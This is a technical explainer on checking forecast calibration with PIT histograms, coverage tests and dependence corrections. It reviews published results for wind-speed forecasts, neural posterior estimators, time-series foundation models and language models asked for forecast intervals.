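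A safety check should reject biased forecasts, since their intervals miss the outcome too often. The paper suggests increasing the stated variance until the forecasts pass, but with a bias of one standard deviation, the 95% intervals would have to become 35% wider. The forecaster should therefore check the mean z-score and correct any bias before increasing the variance.

### Very large samples and tolerance bands

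With enough data, a test rejects any forecast that isn't perfect. If the actual errors are larger than stated by a small fraction ε, the standard deviation of the z-scores over N cases is above 1 by about ε√(2N) standard errors. For ε = 1%, this reaches two standard errors at 20,000 cases. The 95% intervals then cover 94.8% of outcomes, a shortfall few people would care about.

*Recipes* deals with this by adding a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, to the band. The one-sided test then accepts the forecasts if the observed coverage at every nominal level c is at least

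c − threshold − tolerance.

The tolerance should reflect how the forecasts will be used. If width is the only fault, a shortfall of 0.05 corresponds to errors about 11% larger than stated. But a tolerance of 0.05 would also allow 95% intervals to miss 10% of the time, twice the stated rate, so a smaller tolerance would often make more sense at high levels.

*Recipes* calls this rule an equivalence test, a method from drug trials for showing that two treatments have nearly the same effect. But an equivalence test assumes that the difference is too large unless the data show otherwise, whereas this rule accepts forecasts unless the data show that they are bad. Almost any forecasts will therefore pass if the sample is very small.

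To show that coverage really is within the tolerance, the threshold has to be added instead of subtracted:

observed coverage ≥ c − tolerance + threshold.

With a tolerance of 0.05, this takes about 600 cases even if the observed coverage is exactly right at every level. In practice it takes more, because the observed curve varies by chance.

Another option is to estimate the error ratio and report its uncertainty. With 10,000 unbiased normal z-scores, an observed standard deviation of 1.03 has a 95% interval from about 1.016 to 1.044. The predictive intervals are then almost certainly too narrow, but only by a few per cent, and the user can decide whether this matters.

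### Dependence between cases

All these bands and thresholds assume independent cases. SBC satisfies this assumption because each round simulates its own dataset, but weather forecasts on consecutive days often have similar errors.

Marzban and colleagues simulated series of 1,000 cases in which forecasts and observations had the same distribution and successive values had a correlation of 0.7. One of the resulting rank histograms sloped so clearly that a reader would have concluded the forecasts were biased. This was an extreme example, and when they plotted the variation over 20 such simulations, the histograms were consistent with a flat one.

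A rough calculation shows how much information correlation removes. Suppose the z-scores are normal and each has correlation ρ with the one before it, with the correlation falling to ρ², ρ³ and so on at longer gaps. The variance of their mean is then larger than for independent cases by a factor of

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

and the variance of their mean square by a factor of

(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.7 the factors are 5.7 and 2.9, so 1,000 cases measure bias only as precisely as about 180 independent ones would, and width as precisely as about 340. Correlated errors so produce false slopes more easily than false U's. *Recipes* assumes that dependence over time is usually weak enough to ignore, but ignoring it here would be a serious mistake.

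For real forecasts, Marzban and colleagues use a block bootstrap to measure how much the height of each bar in the rank histogram varies. They cut the record into blocks of about three months, which preserves the correlation within each block, then draw blocks at random with replacement and make a new histogram from them. After many repetitions, they summarize each bar's heights in a box plot. Their 19 years of temperature and wind forecasts, one every five days, gave them plenty of blocks, but a single year would give only about four.

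Dependence between nearby locations causes the same problem. A forecast for 1,000 neighbouring grid points on one day may contain only a few independent errors. Heinrich warns that treating such points as separate cases makes histograms much harder to interpret and can rule out a formal test.

The usual bands can also be too wide, as with leave-one-out PIT values, which are correlated with each other. Tesso and Vehtari show that these correlations depend on the model's effective number of parameters relative to the number of observations. They are negligible for a simple model with plenty of data, but with a complex model, a cumulative curve can stay inside the usual band even though the model is wrong.

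Their tests calculate a p-value for each point, convert each p to tan((0.5 − p)π), and compare the average of the converted values with a Cauchy distribution. If the model is right, each converted value follows this distribution, whose tails are so heavy that correlation between the values hardly affects the probability of a very large average. A version that uses the sorted PIT values was meant to reject 5% of good fits but rejected between 0.4% and 6.8%, depending on the model and the amount of data.

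Tesso and Vehtari also colour the parts of the cumulative curve that contribute most to a rejection. In one example with 200 correlated PIT values, the curve stayed inside the ordinary 95% band, but their method detected a problem and marked the suspicious parts in red.

Dependence can also come from how the forecaster calculates the PIT values. Lis showed that a shared reference sample makes ordinary thresholds too strict, while a rolling sample suppresses the variation. No single correction covers every kind of dependence, so the forecaster has to know the source of the dependence.

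### An automatic interpreter

A lopsided or many-peaked histogram can be hard to interpret even when there is little noise. Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis*, trained a small neural network to help. It takes a PIT histogram with 20 bars and estimates the distribution that the outcomes actually follow. The user can compare this estimate with a standard normal forecast.

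Podsztavek and colleagues made the training data by keeping the forecast fixed at a standard normal distribution and drawing the outcomes from mixtures of two normal distributions. They randomly varied the distance between the two components, their variances and their weights. Each training histogram contained 10,000 PIT values. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units and models the outcomes as a mixture of five normal distributions.

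In the first test, the outcome could be near either of two values for the same input, but the model could only forecast a normal distribution. The interpreter correctly showed two peaks. On data about the release years of songs and the structure of proteins, its output suggested skewed outcomes. Podsztavek and colleagues replaced the normal forecasts with flexible mixtures, and the continuous ranked probability score, a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, fell by about 7% for songs and 17% for proteins. It fell by 4% for a power plant's output, where the original histogram was nearly flat.

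These improvements don't show how much the interpreter contributed, because anyone could have tried a flexible mixture without it. A simpler calculation gives much of the same information. The PIT density is the outcome density divided by the forecast density, so multiplying the forecast's normal curve by the height of each bar gives a rough picture of the outcomes. If the rightmost of 20 bars is twice the uniform height, outcomes more than 1.64 standard deviations above the forecast mean are twice as common as the forecast implies. The network smooths this picture and makes it easier to read.

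The network cannot recover information that the histogram has lost, such as whether a U shape comes from a seasonal bias or from narrow intervals. It might also mistake noise for peaks or skewness when the sample is small, because it was trained on smooth histograms. Chance moved each bar in those histograms by only about 4% of its height, compared with 44% in a histogram of 100 cases.

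## What the check has found in real forecasting systems

Published studies often report only part of the PIT distribution, such as the coverage of a single interval, which limits what a reader can conclude about interval width. The wind-speed study by Gneiting and colleagues reports more than most, with full PIT histograms for three methods tested on the same hours.

### Wind speed at the Stateline wind farm

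Three methods each produced 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of the hourly average wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. The forecasts covered May to November 2003. The persistence method starts from the latest wind speed and adds to it, one at a time, the 19 most recent errors made by forecasting no change, which gives a small ensemble. The autoregressive method fits a daily cycle and a standard time-series model, and gives its forecast as a normal distribution. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two nearby weather towers and changes its model with the weather pattern.

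| Method | PIT histogram | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 90% intervals (m/s) | Average score (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | flat | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | hump | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | flat | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive method's inner intervals are too wide but its outer ones are about right, although a hump usually means that intervals are too wide throughout. Of its PIT values, 55.6% fall between 0.25 and 0.75, where 50% should, and 9.6% fall in the outermost 5% at each end combined, where 10% should. If a normal forecast's only fault were its width, 55.6% coverage at the 50% level would imply an error ratio of about 0.88, and the 90% intervals would contain 93.8% of the outcomes. They contained 90.4%, so the errors have fatter tails than the forecast, as in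 the earlier Laplace example. Narrowing every interval by 12% would have made the 90% intervals too narrow.

The order of the PIT values suggests a cause. Their squared distances from 0.5 were positively correlated for up to five hours, so large errors came in runs. The model's variance changed only slowly, as its 40-day training window moved forward. Its intervals were therefore probably too wide in steady hours and too narrow in changeable ones, and combining the errors from both produces fat tails. Gneiting and others had earlier found that letting the variance respond to recent conditions improved the forecasts.

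The other two histograms look equally flat, although the 90% persistence intervals are 41% wider. The persistence method fails the check for independence because its PIT values are correlated two hours apart, while those of correct two-hour forecasts can be correlated only up to one hour apart.

The regime-switching method's 90% intervals miss slightly too often, 11.6% of the time instead of 10%. If the 5,136 cases were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the errors are normal, widening the intervals by about 5% would correct the miss rate, and they would still be much narrower than those of the other methods.

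The histograms don't show at which wind speeds the forecasts went wrong. Gneiting and colleagues found a problem at the low end by comparing the average forecast with the distribution of observed speeds. The forecasts gave some probability to a wind speed of zero, but hourly averages below 1 metre per second almost never occurred. A version of the regime-switching method that no longer concentrated probability at zero performed slightly but consistently better.

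### Neural networks that estimate posteriors

Neural posterior estimation trains a network on many simulated pairs of parameter values and datasets to return an approximate posterior for a new dataset. The method suits SBC because the trained network can be used on every simulated dataset without refitting.

Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, ran the check on a damped oscillation with unknown amplitude, decay rate and frequency. For each of 200 true values drawn from the prior, the network produced 1,000 posterior samples. The coverage curves for all three parameters are slightly below the diagonal, and Mishra-Sharma describes the posteriors as mildly overconfident.

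A coverage curve uses folded PIT values, so it shows that the true values were somewhat too far from the middle of the posterior but not which side they were on. The ranks themselves would show whether the misses were split evenly between the two sides, as they should be if the only fault is the width of the intervals.

The sample is also small for such a mild effect. With 200 cases, the standard error of the coverage is 3.5 percentage points at the 50% level and 2.1 at the 90% level. At an error ratio of 1.1, coverage would fall short by only 4.0 and 3.5 points. The agreement between the three parameters is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three curves come from the same network and the same 200 datasets. The check does rule out an error as large as that of the variational posterior for the eight schools, which needed widening by a factor of about 2.5.

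These datasets came from the model that the network had learned. Mishra-Sharma warns that the SBC result doesn't extend to the paper's main experiments, in which a language model proposes candidate models and their priors. One task was to use simulated images to estimate the average number of dark-matter clumps in a set of galaxies. The true value was 35, but with four images one run gave 4 ± 2, more than 15 posterior standard deviations too low. The images contained little information about the number, so the method selected a candidate whose prior allowed only a few clumps. With 20 images, the estimate was 36 ± 10. SBC on the chosen candidate could have produced a flat histogram in both cases, since it would have drawn the true values from the candidate's own prior.

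### General-purpose time-series models

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series from many fields, then forecasts new series without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models and two baselines: ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. The six datasets contain product reviews, shop sales, glucose levels, heart rates, crime reports and patent filings. The main test used about 450,000 overlapping forecasts, each 64 steps long.

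Three measures summarise the results:

- The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) takes the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% and averages the absolute gap between each nominal level and the share of outcomes at or below the quantile. It measures how far the cumulative PIT curve is from the diagonal at nine points.
- The centred calibration error (CCE) is the nominal level minus the coverage, averaged over the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. Positive values mean that the intervals contain too few outcomes. Like a coverage curve, it uses folded PIT values.
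- The scaled interval width divides the width of an interval by the distance between the same two quantiles of the actual series.

The table gives the CCE in percentage points.

| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | −2.4 to 0.7 | −4.0 | −35.1 |
| Shop sales | −2.6 to 5.1 | −20.3 | −25.9 |
| Glucose | −5.0 to 3.4 | −17.2 | −28.0 |
| Heart rate | −6.1 to 10.5 | −24.3 | −41.1 |
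| Crime | −4.1 to 1.5 | −20.7 | −33.7 |
| Patents | 2.8 to 20.1 | 32.2 | 3.1 |

Every model's coverage was too low on the patents data. On the other data, the foundation models' intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide. The baselines' intervals were mostly too wide. On heart rates, the four ARIMA intervals covered an average of 91% of outcomes, when they should have covered 50%.

ARIMA's result probably reflects a fault in this implementation rather than in the method. Adler and colleagues also tested the models on pure standard normal noise, for which a fitted ARIMA model should give nearly perfect intervals. The ARIMA intervals were 2.03 times as wide as they should have been, and the CCE of −24.4 points implies almost the same factor. One possible cause is that the code treated half the width of a 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard deviations, as one standard deviation.

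The finding about the foundation models is also weaker than it appears. The CCE is an average over series, so intervals that are too narrow for some series can offset intervals that are too wide for others, much as errors cancelled in the Canadian weather ensemble. The PCE avoids this cancellation between series, but Adler and colleagues apply a lenient standard to it, regarding values below 0.05 as good. If width were the only fault, a normal forecast with an error ratio of 1.38 would have a PCE of 0.05, and its 95% intervals would contain only 84% of the outcomes.

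Comparing the two measures helps separate width errors from bias. A symmetric PIT histogram can't have a PCE above 0.222, a value it reaches when half the PIT values are at each end or when all are in the middle. On the patents data, the PCE was 0.259 for the foundation model YingLong, 0.247 for ARIMA and 0.242 for N-BEATS. Wrong widths alone can't explain these values, so some forecasts must have been off-centre.

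The foundation models did become overconfident in longer, 256-step forecasts when they had to use their own predictions as input. One common way of feeding predictions back often gave a CCE above 15 points when a model predicted only 16 or 32 steps at a time. Predicting more steps at once reduced the CCE, as did following 100 randomly drawn continuations separately, which preserves more of the uncertainty from one block to the next.

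Because the PCE ignores the sign of each gap, it can't distinguish a U-shaped histogram from a humped one. *TORNADO* (2026) gives an example from neural forecasts of a turbulent fluid. Two of the methods, labelled SI and DDIM, had similar calibration errors, but the histogram was humped for SI and U-shaped for DDIM, so SI's intervals need to be narrower and DDIM's wider.

### Language models asked for intervals

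*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The answers appeared in news articles between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. Every model's coverage fell short of 90%, ranging from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the shortfall.

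Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models' intervals are too narrow. But coverage at one level shows only how many outcomes fall outside the interval, not how many fall on each side. If the forecasts are normal distributions that all have the same fault, either of the following faults would produce Gemini's 79.1% coverage.

| Fault | Outcomes below the interval | Outcomes above the interval | Correction |
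|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio of 1.31 | 10.5% | 10.5% | widen by 31% |
| Forecasts too low by 0.81 standard deviations | 0.7% | 20.2% | move upwards |

The data could settle this, because the prompt also asked for a median. Without bias, about half the answers should be above the median, and the answers outside the interval should be split evenly between the two ends.

Results at other levels suggest that a single widening factor wouldn't be enough. Qin and Andriushchenko also requested 80% and 95% intervals from three models, and the shortfall grew with the level because the models widened their intervals too little when asked for more confidence. An error ratio of 1.31 at every level would make the shortfall shrink instead, from 12.8 points at 80% to 10.9 at 90% and 8.5 at 95%.

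The paper also reports that coverage falls as the true answer gets larger, from above 80% for most models when the answer is between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it exceeds 100,000. This is harder to interpret because grouping by the outcome distorts the results even for perfect forecasts. Grouping by the predicted median would avoid the problem.

Later models have done better on at least one task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked for the 10% and 90% quantiles of the results, which form an 80% interval. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Vivalt reports that about 80% of the results fell inside the intervals, and that the intervals were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

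Vivalt's prompts told the models to include sampling variability, so the forecasts were, as they should be, for the estimates the studies would report rather than the true effects. The main sample has 1,459 questions but only 36 papers, and results within a paper are related. In the worst case, where all of a paper's results fall inside their intervals or all fall outside, the standard error of the coverage would be 6.7 percentage points. Coverage close to 80% in this sample is therefore compatible with intervals that are moderately too narrow or too wide.

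Good coverage on one task doesn't carry over to others. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), nominal 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments contained between 45.8% and 53.5% of outcomes, depending on the information in the prompt. In a related test on changes in accuracy, the average interval width doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. If the errors were normal, doubling every interval around the same centre would have raised coverage to about 90%. The extra width must have gone largely to intervals that already contained the outcome or still missed it, or the centres must have moved.

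*CausalDS* (2026) tries to separate these faults. Twelve models analysed data with known causal effects and gave a point estimate and a 95% interval for each effect. Only 39% of the 2,231 intervals contained the true effect. The study divides the misses into intervals that were well centred but too narrow and intervals centred too far from the true effect. The classification of any single miss depends on how large an error one accepts in the estimate. The distribution of signed errors over many cases is better evidence of a constant bias.

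### Upper quantiles in simulated worlds

A language model's forecast can also be wrong on just one side. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this in *Is Capability a Liability?* using FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer players build competing civilisations. They stopped each game partway through and gave 28 language models a written report of the game's state. The models then predicted quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or territory at seven later times, giving the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles.

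At the nearest time, models with higher general benchmark scores tended to make better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy, measured by the continuous ranked probability score. At the furthest time the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to make worse forecasts, mainly because they raised the 90% quantile to follow growth that often ended in war or collapse. The calibration of the 10% quantile barely changed.

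Merrill and colleagues reproduced the effect with 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention. The correlation was −0.62 for these epidemics and +0.61 for series with linear growth and a similar drop, so a sudden drop alone doesn't make the more capable models worse.

An upper quantile that is too high leaves too few PIT values near 1. Suppose the upper half of a normal forecast is twice as wide as it should be and the lower half is correct. The lower half of the histogram is flat, but the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 holds 19.4% of the values and the bin from 0.9 to 1 holds only 0.5%. The mean is below 0.5. Narrowing both sides of the interval would make the lower side too narrow.

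**The models' actual PIT values had the opposite fault.** For the four quantities most likely to decline, only 61% of the outcomes at the furthest time were below the 90% quantile, averaged over the models, so the highest tenth of the PIT scale held 39% of the values instead of 10%. Another 44% were below the median, leaving 17% between the median and the 90% quantile instead of 40%. For 1,339 historical series of measles cases, forecast 16 weeks ahead, the highest tenth held 79%.

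More capable models had less of this fault. The share of outcomes below their 90% quantile was higher, and so closer to 90%. The rank correlation between capability and this share was 0.53 for the games and 0.54 for measles. The share below the 10% quantile showed no clear relationship with capability. By this measure, raising the upper quantile improved calibration. Merrill and colleagues call outcomes in the upper tail rare, which is hard to reconcile with these shares.

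Calibration and accuracy can rank forecasts differently because a PIT value doesn't record distance in the original units. Suppose six of ten outcomes are 100 and the other four are 300. A 90% quantile of 200 has 60% of the outcomes below it, while a quantile of 5,000 has all of them below it, which is closer to the nominal 90%. Under the quantile score, one component of the continuous ranked probability score, the penalty is 0.1 per unit when the quantile is too high and 0.9 per unit when it is too low. The average penalty is 42 for the quantile of 200 and 482 for the quantile of 5,000.

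Some real overshoots were far larger. In a forecast of Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave medians about seven million times higher than the actual outcome. The PIT value in such a case is below 0.5, as it would be if the median had been only 1% too high.
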